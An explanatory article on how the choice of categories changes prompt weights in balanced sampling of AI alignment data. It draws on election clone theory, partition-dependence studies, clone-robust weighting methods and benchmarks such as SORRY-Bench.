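# How the choice of categories shapes balanced sampling of AI alignment data

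## What is category-balanced sampling, and why is alignment data balanced?

Developers train a language model on alignment data to shape how it behaves toward users. This training comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict general text. Each item of alignment data starts with a prompt, which is a request that somebody typed or might have typed. The developer pairs the prompt with an answer for the model to imitate, a rating of an answer, or a comparison between two answers. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into collecting prompts, collecting responses, building a judge that scores the responses, and training the model. Category balancing is a way of choosing the prompts.

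In category-balanced sampling, a developer draws the same number of prompts from each category, regardless of how many prompts the category contains. The developer first sorts the prompt pool, which is all the requests available for training, into categories such as coding, politics and religion. These form a category list, or taxonomy. Proportional sampling instead draws from each category in proportion to its size, which on average gives the same mix as picking prompts at random from the whole pool.

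### Where prompts come from, and why pools are lopsided

In Anthropic's early alignment work, crowdworkers wrote to a model about any topic that interested them, so there was probably no pool of prompts to sample from. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build alignment data, found nothing in the company's later publications about how it selects prompts. Developers of open models disclose more. The team behind the open model *Apertus* (2025) took an existing collection and used another language model to mark the ideologically controversial prompts. The team then added prompts from two other collections to the controversial group, ending with 380,537 uncontroversial prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. These additions are part of the reason controversial prompts make up 16 percent of the pool.

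Other developers draw on logs of real use. The company Reflection built training conversations for its model Beam from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real user queries, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Some developers generate prompts with a model. Yasunaga's team at Meta showed a model three to five example prompts at a time, had it write another, and repeated this until they had 100 million distinct prompts. Developers can also balance a set as they generate it. The instructions for political prompts in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) call for roughly equal numbers of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral questions, spread over at least twelve families of issues.

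Without balancing, a pool reflects whatever its contributors happened to want. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 judgments from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. About 30 percent of the prompts were about programming and software development. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and 205 were versions of the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Machine-written prompts are also skewed. Yasunaga and colleagues found that theirs included too many common requests, such as a plan for three days in Seattle, and too few like a medical question with detailed symptoms and lab results.

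These raw proportions depend heavily on where and when somebody collected the pool, so they are not a neutral record of what people need. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), tasks associated with computer and mathematical occupations make up 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts computer programming at 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages as of June 2025. Some of that gap comes from different definitions and dates, and from counting conversations rather than messages. Some may come from what each company leaves out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that the figures therefore probably understate technical use.

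The mix of uses in a pool of conversations also depends on when and where they were collected. Personal use rises from around 35 percent of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a comparison of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that health and wellness was central to personal use in all four countries, but that religious queries also stood out in Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. A developer who samples in proportion to the pool is therefore also choosing a particular mix of uses.

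### The sampling rules

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts but can train on only 1,000 of them. Of the 10,000, 6,000 are about coding, 2,500 are about writing, 700 are about politics, 500 are requests for counseling, and 300 are about religion.

Proportional sampling gives every prompt a one in ten chance of being drawn, so the training set gets 600 of the 6,000 coding prompts and 30 of the 300 religion prompts. Balanced sampling takes 200 from each category, which gives each religion prompt a two in three chance and each coding prompt a one in thirty chance. A religion prompt is then 20 times as likely to be drawn as a coding prompt, only because the coding category is 20 times as large.

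Between these extremes lies a range of compromises, governed by a number called the sampling exponent. If category c holds n_c prompts, the developer gives it the share

share of c = n_c^a / (sum of n_k^a over all categories k)

where a is the exponent. With a = 1 this is proportional sampling. With a = 0 every term equals one and the shares come out equal. To find how often any single prompt will turn up, divide its category's share by the category's size, which is how *MedVision* (2025), a project on medical images, assigns a weight to each training example. It follows that a religion prompt's advantage over a coding prompt is 20^(1−a), which is 20 at a = 0 and about 4.5 at a = 0.5.

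A cruder method is to cap each category, keeping at most a fixed number of prompts and discarding the rest. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a pool of 116,956 samples, of which 50,000 came from a single database of software vulnerabilities. The developers limited each subcategory to 5,000 samples, wrote synthetic examples for categories that still had few, and finished with 78,358. A cap alone shrinks the largest categories but leaves small ones unchanged, so it reduces the imbalance without making all categories equal in size.

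Here is what each rule does to the invented pool, with 1,000 draws and rounded figures:

| Category | In the pool | Proportional (a = 1) | Exponent a = 0.5 | Cap of 1,000, then proportional | Balanced (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 600 | 400 | 286 | 200 |
| Writing | 2,500 | 250 | 258 | 286 | 200 |
| Politics | 700 | 70 | 137 | 200 | 200 |
| Counseling | 500 | 50 | 116 | 143 | 200 |
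| Religion | 300 | 30 | 89 | 86 | 200 |

Many papers write the exponent as 1/T and call T the temperature. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists temperatures from 1.43 to 3.33 reported by developers of multilingual models, which correspond to exponents from about 0.7 down to 0.3. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) mixed language tasks and found that, under this rule, T = 2, an exponent of one half, did best on most of them. But those categories were languages and tasks, and an exponent that works well for balancing Swahili and English may work poorly for balancing religion and coding.

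The size of the pool also limits balancing. Suppose the developer wants 5,000 prompts instead of 1,000. Equal shares would require 1,000 religion prompts, but only 300 exist, so the model would see each one more than three times on average. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), a paper on Chinese dialects, rejects equal sampling of dialects because the model risks overfitting, which means fitting the few available examples too closely to do well on new ones. Chen and colleagues describe a method called UniMax that limits repetition and keeps the shares as even as that limit allows. If the developer may use no prompt twice, the sample includes all 300 religion prompts, all 500 counseling prompts, and all 700 politics prompts, and coding and writing split the remaining 3,500 places. Proportional sampling has an advantage here because, for a given budget, it minimizes repetition in the most heavily repeated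 category.

### Reasons for balancing

One reason to balance alignment data is to cover small categories better. Thirty religion prompts can't span many traditions or many kinds of question, and a model trained on the proportional draw would see little else on the subject during alignment. Yasunaga and colleagues worried that random draws from their 100 million prompts would overemphasize common requests and hurt performance on harder ones. They used an algorithm to sort the prompts into a million clusters, which in effect served as unnamed categories. Each cluster is a group of prompts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, built so that similar texts get similar numbers. To balance across the clusters, they picked 50,000 of them for each round of training and took one unused prompt from each.

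The categories can also be something other than topics. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 queries to cover fifteen qualities wanted in an answer, including candor, creativity and care with numbers. In *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew mathematics problems evenly from elementary, middle, high school and college levels, and within each level tried to spread them evenly over more than 1,000 points of knowledge.

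Developers also balance data to avoid near-duplicate prompts. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which similar and repetitive prompts made models worse. Pools contain many such prompts, and people who write prompts on request also repeat themselves. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports that one team's training prompts were unusually similar to one another because the team had phrased the same question again and again.

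Category balancing is a rather poor way to reduce repetition. Suppose 30 percent of the prompts in both coding and religion are rewordings of a single question. A proportional draw includes about 180 of these rewordings from coding and 9 from religion, while a balanced draw includes 60 from each. Balancing therefore reduces the number of repeats from a large category but increases the number from a small one. Developers who care about repetition have to deal with it directly, as Reflection did when it allowed at most three identical prompts from any cluster of WildChat conversations.

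Mistakes also do more harm in some categories than in others. Bad advice to someone in distress does more damage than a clumsy paragraph in a cover letter, so a developer may want counseling to make up a larger share of the training data than it does of users' requests. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning in *DT-Guard* to a guardrail, a model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. They sampled across nine types of risk so that frequent types would not crowd out "sparse but deployment-critical" ones, such as politically sensitive content.

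This last reason supports giving some categories more weight than they have in the pool, but it is a much weaker argument for giving them all the same weight. Liu and colleagues aimed for a ratio of 5.5 to 4 to 0.5 among safe, unsafe and borderline examples. Reflection ranks safety as its highest priority, yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that dedicated safety examples make up 1.62 percent of the demonstrations in one stage of alignment training, and only 0.18 percent of the text, because they are short. Reflection also trains for safety in a later stage. If stakes determine the weights, somebody has to judge the stakes, and equal weights are only one possible result. Whether balancing improves the trained model has to be tested by experiment.

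### Three decisions behind one number

The balanced draw contains 200 religion prompts because somebody included religion in the list of categories, somebody (or more likely a model) decided which prompts count as religion, and somebody decided that religion should make up a fifth of the training set.

Lin and colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan, for example, built their list of categories by having a general model suggest labels, merging synonyms, removing rare labels and having human annotators refine the result. To assign prompts to categories, they trained a smaller model that reached 90 percent accuracy on their test set. They set the weights during training by tracking separate tests for each type of task and adjusting the proportions where the model was learning too little or fitting its examples too closely.

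The decisions interact, so it is hard to judge any of them alone. For example, a user might ask what to say at dinner when their parents have stopped speaking to a sister who left their church. Under the balanced rule, this prompt has a two in three chance of selection if the classifier files it under religion, but a two in five chance if it files it under counseling. If the list had no religion category, the classifier would have to file the prompt elsewhere. A developer who looks only at the weights will see five equal shares and no sign of a problem.

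### Training sets, test sets and usage statistics

People sort prompts into categories for purposes other than training. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) is a test set of 5,717 Kazakh prompts in eleven safety categories, each with between 506 and 562 prompts, so a model's score in each category rests on about the same amount of evidence. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of how chatbots behave socially, labels its 969 queries with thirteen topics only to describe them and does not balance them, so a third of the queries concern personal development. For its usage statistics, Anthropic sorts conversations by what they produce, using more than thirty types of output such as explanations and documents.

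Findings about one of these uses don't automatically hold for the others. Jung and colleagues found that the ranking of models on LMArena differs from one group of prompts to another, so changing the weights of the groups can change the overall ranking. This recalculates the ranking from a fixed set of votes, whereas changing the weights in a training set changes the model itself. Extra counseling examples may well alter its answers about religion or its manner in a coding session, and a reweighted average of old scores can't predict those effects. Usage statistics are even further removed from the effects of training, because they count how often people ask for something, and a rare request may need many training examples or hardly any.

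## How does the list of categories set the weight of each request?

Under category-balanced sampling, two numbers determine how likely a prompt is to enter the training set. One is the number of categories on the list, K. The other is the number of prompts in the prompt's own category, n. Each draw lands in that category with probability 1/K and then on the particular prompt with probability 1/n, so

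weight of a prompt = 1 / (K · n)

With five categories, a religion prompt in the invented pool of 10,000 has a weight of 1/(5 · 300), or 1/1,500, and a coding prompt has a weight of 1/(5 · 6,000), or 1/30,000. Proportional sampling would give each of them 1/10,000. Balancing therefore multiplies a prompt's weight by 6.7 for religion, 4 for counseling and 2.9 for politics, and cuts it to four fifths for writing and one third for coding. It raises the weight of prompts in categories smaller than the average, which is 2,000 prompts here, and lowers the weight of prompts in larger ones.

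The formula doesn't use the content of the prompt. Both K and n depend on where the category boundaries are, so a developer can change a request's weight just by editing the list.

### Splitting and merging categories

Suppose someone finds "religion" too coarse and splits it into Christianity, Islam and Buddhism, each with 100 of the 300 religion prompts. Three of the seven categories are now religious, so religion gets 3/7 of the draws, or about 429 out of 1,000. With only 300 religion prompts in the pool, each is drawn 1.4 times on average. Coding drops from 200 draws to 143, although the coding category hasn't changed.

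Someone else might merge religion, politics and counseling into one category of sensitive topics and sample from it in proportion to the number of prompts on each topic. Published lists differ on whether counseling is a separate category. The merger leaves three categories, each with a third of the draws. Religion accounts for 300 of the 1,500 prompts in the merged category, so it makes up a fifth of a third, or 6.7 percent, of the training set.

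The same 300 prompts can thus fill 43 percent of a balanced training set or less than 7 percent. The range is narrower for larger sampling exponents, as these shares for religion show:

| List | Balanced (a = 0) | Exponent a = 0.5 | Proportional (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is one of five categories | 20% | 8.9% | 3% |
| Religion split into three traditions | 43% | 14.5% | 3% |
| Religion merged with politics and counseling | 6.7% | 4.7% | 3% |

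A short calculation gives the general rule. A category of n prompts has an unnormalized weight of n^a, the numerator in the formula for its share. If somebody splits the category into m equal parts, each part holds n/m prompts, and together they weigh

m · (n/m)^a = m^(1−a) · n^a

The split therefore multiplies the category's unnormalized weight by m^(1−a). Under strict balance (a = 0), the factor is m, so splitting religion into three traditions triples its weight. Religion's share rises from 20 to 43 percent, rather than to 60, because the total weight also grows. At a = 0.5, the factor is the square root of m, or about 1.7 for three traditions. At a = 1, the factor is 1, so the split has no effect.

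Among rules that set a category's weight from its size alone, only proportional sampling is unaffected by splitting categories. If splitting a category never changes its total weight, then a category of n prompts must weigh the same as n categories of one prompt each, so its weight is n times that of a single prompt. This argument doesn't cover rules that use other information, such as Neyman allocation, which also depends on how varied each category is.

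When each category is capped, splitting a category changes the weights only if it has more prompts than the cap allows. With a cap of 1,000 prompts per category, splitting religion changes nothing because it has only 300 prompts. But if coding is split into six programming languages with 1,000 prompts each, all 6,000 are included instead of 1,000. Coding then rises from 29 percent of the capped pool to 71 percent, and religion falls from 8.6 percent to 3.5 percent.

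Real splits are rarely equal, and under strict balance this makes the weights of individual prompts more uneven. If the three traditions have 280, 10 and 10 prompts, each tradition still gets 143 of the 1,000 draws, so every prompt from the two small traditions would appear in training about 14 times.

### Clones in elections

Election theorists study a closely related problem involving clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks together, with nobody else in between. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) traces the study of clones to Nicolaus Tideman, who in 1987 asked which voting rules let a party gain or lose by running more of them. According to *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), a rule is independent of clones if removing one clone changes neither whether any given candidate outside the group wins nor whether the winner comes from the group.

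The Borda count fails this test. Under this rule, a voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by three points to two. Now add a candidate B2, whom every voter ranks directly below B. A gets two points from each of the first three voters, for a total of six. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the others, for a total of seven, so B now wins even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

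Under balanced sampling, splitting a category gives its subject more draws, because the subject then has more entries on the list. In plurality voting, adding near-identical candidates has the opposite effect. It hurts each one's chances, because they divide their supporters' votes.

Voting theorists have found rules that are independent of clones, or nearly so. Tideman's own proposal, ranked pairs, is independent except in some elections with tied margins. *Split Cycle* (2020) adds that a later version fixes those cases but does not treat all voters alike.

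These rules don't help a developer much, because they identify clones from the ballots. A pool of prompts has no ballots, so someone has to decide whether Christianity and Islam are exact clones, near-clones or separate subjects. They certainly aren't exact clones, and according to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), the guarantees for exact clones generally fail for near-clones. Two of the better rules, including ranked pairs, still often worked well on real election data.

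### Partition dependence in human judgment

A developer who sets the weights by hand may still be influenced by the list of categories. People who divide something among listed options tend toward equal shares, so their answers change with the list. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) called this partition dependence in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*.

One of their experiments asked how a university should divide financial aid among income brackets. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated it with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where financial aid had been a subject of campus protest. Some participants saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above that, while others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The first group gave 94.7 percent of the aid to families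 at or below $75,000, and the second group gave them 49.4 percent.

Strictly equal shares would have produced 83 and 17 percent. Participants in both groups favored poorer families, but that preference narrowed the gap that the brackets alone would create by only about a third. In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues showed participants both sets of brackets and had them assign themselves to one by the last digit of their student number. The effect persisted even though they could all see that the brackets were arbitrary.

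The same thing happens when people estimate probabilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They found that the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

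The effect looks real for dividing up money and probabilities, but less certain for simple choices. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four earlier studies with 603 Americans and found the effect in most scenarios. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, notes that seven of the eleven effects they estimated were in the same direction as the originals but smaller. An experiment in which people chose candies from bowls has failed to replicate several times and replicated once.

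None of these participants were building training sets, and developers who know their prompts well may be less influenced by the list of categories. Still, a person assigning percentages to seven categories, three of them religious, would probably give religion a different total share than a person assigning percentages to five.

A study of wealth suggests that reporting the weight per prompt would partly remedy this. Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, asked Americans what share of national wealth the richest fifth should hold. The average answer was 27 percent when the richest fifth was listed as one group and 48 percent when it was split into three. In another experiment, participants rated the fairness of an existing distribution. The grouping affected their ratings when the figures were each group's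 total wealth, but had no statistically significant effect when they were averages per percentile of the population. The weight per prompt is the equivalent of that average for a training set. A 20 percent share for religion looks modest in a list of five equal shares, but someone would question it if the report said that each religion prompt counts 6.7 times as much as it does in the pool.

### The principle of indifference

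Equal shares can also be defended philosophically by the principle of indifference, or of insufficient reason, which gives each of K mutually exclusive possibilities a probability of 1/K if nothing favors any of them. The long-standing objection is that K depends on how the possibilities are described. Ding and Feldman discuss an example from the original experiments. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week seems to leave two possibilities, so Sunday gets one half, but asking which day will be the hottest leaves seven, so Sunday gets one seventh.

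John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle of indifference its modern name, tried to fix it in 1921 by restricting it to alternatives that nobody can divide further into alternatives of the same kind. That works well enough for days of the week. In a prompt pool, the smallest unit is the single prompt, so the restricted principle gives every prompt equal weight. This is proportional sampling, which makes the restriction awkward for supporters of balancing.

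Even single prompts are not a neutral unit, since pools contain many rewordings of one question, and it is unclear whether twenty rewordings count as twenty alternatives or one. More fundamentally, the principle of indifference is about what to believe when one knows nothing, but a developer who balances a pool usually knows how many prompts each category has. Balancing assumes that the categories matter equally, which is a value judgment that ignorance can't justify.

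### Nested balancing

One way to stop splits from changing the totals is to arrange the list as a tree. In nested balancing, the developer gives equal shares to the top-level categories, then divides each share equally among its subcategories. If there are K top-level categories, and the prompt's own category has m subcategories, and the prompt's subcategory holds n prompts, then

weight of a prompt = 1 / (K · m · n)

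If the three traditions are grouped under a single "religion" heading, religion still gets 20 percent of the draws. With 100 prompts in each tradition, every religion prompt has a weight of 1/(5 · 3 · 100), or 1/1,500, the same as before the split. Even dividing religion into thirty denominations under that heading would not reduce coding's share.

The protection ends at the top level, where the arithmetic is the same as for a flat list, so trees that all look reasonable can give religion very different shares. If religion, politics and counseling are subcategories of "sensitive topics", and the other top-level categories are coding and writing, religion gets a third of a third, or 11 percent. If the top level has only two categories, one for work (coding and writing) and one for everything else, religion gets a third of a half, or 17 percent. If the three traditions are themselves top-level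 categories, religion's total share is back to 43 percent.

People respond to nesting in much the same way. Xing and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on donations to one international charity fund and four local ones. When all five appeared in a flat list, participants gave an average of 21 percent to the international fund, compared with 20 percent under an equal split among the five. When the local funds appeared as subcategories of a single "local" option, participants gave the international fund 55 percent, compared with 50 percent under an equal split between the two options.

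Intermediate levels in the category tree also affect the weights. If Christianity, Islam and Buddhism sit directly under religion, each gets a third of religion's share. If the tree first splits religion into Christianity and "other religions", with Islam and Buddhism under the second heading, Christianity gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Nesting keeps religion's total the same either way, but it doesn't ensure that the division within religion is sensible.

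### Weights based on similarity

A more ambitious solution is to drop the categories. The developer measures how similar the items are and makes close neighbors share their weight, so that a near-copy adds little to the total. Two recent papers give the mathematics.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, annotators compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm learns from the comparisons a reward function that scores answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The authors call an algorithm robust to approximate clones if, for every set M of answers and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new answer x′ within ε of an existing answer x has only small effects:

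|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r(y) − r′(y)| ≤ δ for every y in M

Here r and r′ are the reward functions before and after the addition. The near-copy must score about the same as the original, and no existing score may change much. The analysis assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the whole population, and that an annotator's opinion can't differ sharply between two almost identical answers.

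The standard algorithm fails this test because it ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. This is essentially a Borda count, so near-copies can distort it, as B2 did in the election above. The paper's alternative gives each answer a weight equal to the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. It then multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of the two answers. The paper proves that the resulting algorithm is robust.

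As a demonstration, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard algorithm's top-ranked topic from romance to art, while the weighted algorithm's scores stayed roughly the same. They note that this demonstration, which used one prompt and simulated annotators, doesn't show how common the problem is.

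The theorem doesn't apply to categories of prompts, because it assumes that annotators compare every pair of items. Annotators aren't asked to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as an answer about prayer and a Python script. The authors expect similar results when people compare only answers to the same question, but they don't prove any. The theorem also concerns the scores of a reward function, whereas category balancing changes how often each prompt appears in training.

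The requirement itself does carry over, and it separates duplicate prompts from duplicate categories, two problems that are easy to confuse. Suppose somebody adds a reworded copy of each of the 300 religion prompts. Religion's share rises from 3 to 5.8 percent under proportional sampling but stays at 20 percent under balanced sampling. If somebody instead splits the religion category, religion's total share changes under balanced sampling but stays at 3 percent under proportional sampling. Balanced sampling thus protects category shares against duplicate prompts but not against duplicate categories, while the reverse is true of proportional sampling.

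Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, are closer to what a developer needs, because their method assigns weights to any collection of items and requires no annotators. Their main application is combining test tasks into an overall score, but they mention unbalanced training data as another. They ask for the following:

- Every item has a positive weight.
- Items in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
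- Items that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
- Moving the items slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy leaves the weights of distant items almost unchanged.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a weighting rule cannot also be expected to give a group of near-copies the same total weight however many members it has. Suppose one item is far away from three others that sit close together. By symmetry, the lone item should get half the weight and the group the other half. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as near-copies, so the third gets a quarter and they get an eighth each. As the distances within the group shrink, the two arrangements become almost identical, but their weights remain different. The same dilemma arises in the tree of religions, where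 Christianity could receive a third or a half.

They also criticize the weighting method of Procaccia and colleagues because it can give close neighbors very different weights. In an example from Procaccia's own paper, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. After a near-copy of the last answer is added, the copy gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer draw a ball of radius r around each item. Each location covered by at least one ball counts as one unit, divided equally among the items whose balls cover it. An item's weight is its share of all the units. They prove that this method meets their five requirements in ordinary Euclidean space, but show that it can break the symmetry requirement under another common distance measure. Exact computation is probably impractical for large collections, so they estimate the weights by random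 sampling. This would take little computation for a list of a few dozen categories.

However, the user chooses the radius, and religion's share depends on it. Suppose the method is applied to the seven-category list with each category as a point, the three religious traditions close together and everything else far away. If r is so small that no balls overlap, each category gets a seventh and religion gets 43 percent, as in flat balancing. If r is much larger than the distances between the traditions, but too small for their balls to reach the other categories, the three balls nearly coincide and religion gets about 20 percent. If r is much larger than all the distances, all seven balls nearly coincide, so each category again gets about a seventh and religion about 43 percent.

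Finding the middle range may be hard in practice. Embeddings often have more than a thousand dimensions, and balls in that many dimensions overlap very little unless their centers are very close together. In 1,500 dimensions, two balls whose centers are a fifth of a radius apart share less than a thousandth of their volume.

The same measure of distance can be turned into weights in several defensible ways. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) grouped test prompts by how models performed on them. One weighting scheme favored prompts far from the center of their group, for diversity, and another favored prompts near the center. Across the weightings they tested, scores changed by as much as 10 percent, and models shifted by as many as five places in a ranking of 14.

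The biggest choice is the distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to whoever applies their method. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), including Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, acknowledge that the clone-robustness guarantee holds only for a given embedding, distance and space of possible answers. For example, if a user asks whether to follow a pastor's advice about debt, an embedding that mostly captures subject matter might place the prompt among questions about church life and make it share its weight with them, while one that captures the kind of help the user wants might place it among requests for counseling.

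## Who writes the category lists?

Every weighting method described so far relies on categories or distances that someone has chosen. For alignment data, the categories mostly come from the developer's staff, company policies and laws, survey research, or a specification for generating synthetic prompts. The source of a list affects which subjects it includes and how finely it divides them, so it also affects the weights.

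### Developers' staff

Baichuan based its list on the company's own prompts. Lin and colleagues collected real user requests and several open datasets, then asked a model to suggest labels. A subject these users seldom raised was unlikely to get a label, and if it did, the staff might have removed the label as too rare.

Removing rare labels keeps a list manageable but makes small subjects harder to cover. Suppose that 6 of the 300 religion prompts in the invented pool are about Sikhism. If Sikhism has no label, a balanced draw of 200 religion prompts contains about four on Sikhism. If it becomes a sixth category, it gets 167 draws, and each of its six prompts appears about 28 times. The person tidying up the labels chooses between these two unattractive results, perhaps without thinking about sampling.

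The finished system describes each prompt along six dimensions: the ability it calls for, attributes such as literary or practical writing, the subject domain, the language, the difficulty, and the number of constraints on the answer. These allow thousands of combinations. A developer still has to decide which dimension to balance, since equal shares for history and IT don't produce equal shares for easy and difficult prompts. Baichuan also uses the labels to send prompts to specialized annotators, so the labels influence who judges the answers.

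Alibaba's Qwen team has disclosed less about its categories. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team had an older Qwen model label the domain of each query "to maintain balanced domain representation". These queries, used in an early stage of training on worked examples of long reasoning, covered mathematics, code, logic and science rather than ordinary conversation. The report doesn't list the domains or their shares, and "balanced" may not mean equal. Even if it does, the share for mathematics would depend on whether it counts as one domain or several.

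Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi k1.5 describes a similar system, which tags prompts by domain and discipline to help balance the subjects used in reinforcement learning. Developers can also borrow lists that people wrote for other purposes, such as the 24 topics OpenAI uses to classify ChatGPT conversations or the categories WebOrganizer uses to sort web pages for pretraining.

### Company policies and laws

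Researchers often draw their categories of harmful requests from existing rules, such as a company's usage policy, which lists what people may not do with its model. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) did this in part indirectly, by merging the categories of ten earlier datasets of unsafe requests, some of which had taken theirs from OpenAI's usage policy. SORRY-Bench tests whether models refuse unsafe requests and is not a training set, but the paper explains in unusual detail how the researchers wrote a list and then balanced it.

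The ten datasets used very different categories. Some had a single category for illegal activity, others separated tax fraud from illegal drug use, and only a few covered legal advice or political campaigning. Xie and colleagues split the broad categories into narrower ones and had GPT-4 assign the existing prompts to the draft list, with a residual category for anything that didn't fit. People then read those residual prompts to see whether the list needed new or narrower categories. Four of the authors decided on the final list.

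The first version had 45 categories. When the authors sorted the earlier prompts into them, they found a large imbalance, with only about a third as many prompts for self-harm as for fraud. They considered neglected categories, including self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations of personal privacy, just as important as the popular ones. They therefore used ten prompts per category, or 450 in all. Nine graduate students and researchers took about five categories each. They could adapt existing prompts, but they wrote most of the set themselves.

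Each category has ten prompts, so the number of categories given to a kind of harm determines how much it counts toward a model's overall score. The current version of the list has 44 categories in four groups. Crimes and other legal wrongs have 19 categories, "potentially inappropriate topics" have 15, and hate speech has five. The remaining five cover advice that a model may not be qualified to give, such as medical or legal advice.

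Suppose a model refuses every request involving hate speech or crime, complies with half the requests on inappropriate topics, and answers every request for advice. It would comply with 28 percent of the prompts, or 38 percent if the four groups had equal weight. Neither weighting is obviously right, but the flat one makes crime count almost four times as much as hate speech because the authors distinguished more kinds of crime.

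The SORRY-Bench list went from 45 categories to 44 when its creators dropped impersonation. The *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) explains that the category had an ambiguous definition and that most models more or less complied with such requests. Ambiguity is a good reason to drop a category, but widespread compliance is an odd one for a test of refusal, because it could mean that the requests are mostly harmless or that most models are unsafe in the same way. Dropping the category also changes scores slightly. If a model complied with all ten impersonation prompts and 132 of the other 440, its compliance rate would fall from 31.6 to 30 percent without any change in its behavior.

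Other researchers broke down 8 government regulations and 16 company policies into a four-level list with 314 risk categories at the lowest level. Basing the categories on written rules is an advantage over relying on intuition. But rules about harm cover a subject only where someone sees a danger in it. SORRY-Bench has a category for missionary promotion of religion but none for ordinary questions about faith, so a developer couldn't use such a list to balance everyday requests.

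### Survey research

Researchers who study disagreement among users often want conversations about values, which are fairly rare in ordinary logs. PRISM, a dataset published in 2024 with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The instruction about values gave examples, including work, religion, family and politics.

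These instructions are a loose category list. Their designers chose to reserve two thirds of the planned conversations for values and controversy. The examples don't fix each topic's share, but they probably make people more likely to write about religion than about, say, health or money.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts to see how people disagree about the same answers. Annotators wrote the other opening prompts and all the later messages, which brings the dataset closer to real use.

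Zhang and colleagues also needed categories for the answers and took most of them from survey research. Two of their dimensions come from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, they found that preferences within each country varied widely along both dimensions. Models' answers varied much less. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average.

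Balancing the prompts doesn't ensure that the candidate answers are varied. A dataset might contain plenty of prompts about grief, but if all the candidate answers are secular, an annotator who would prefer a religious one can't choose it. Zhang and colleagues got more variety by asking a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets of answers that included a traditional one rose to 60 percent.

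*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) took its topics from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. For a sample of respondents, language models turned the survey answers into realistic prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The first draft of the category list therefore came from social scientists who wanted to compare societies.

The survey questions fall into 59 groups. Agarwal and colleagues kept the 41 groups about what people ought to do or value. They dropped the other 18, which cover personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services, or perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, reasoning that neither kind shows what an AI should recommend in a dilemma. That is sensible for their purpose, but it may leave the dataset with fewer everyday situations from religious life than a believer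 would expect.

The grouping of the survey questions also affects how much weight each topic gets. The models wrote five examples for each respondent and question group, so every group has about the same number of examples. The survey puts its questions about desirable qualities in children, such as independence and obedience, in one group. If its designers had split these questions into three groups, the dataset would have three times as many examples about raising children.

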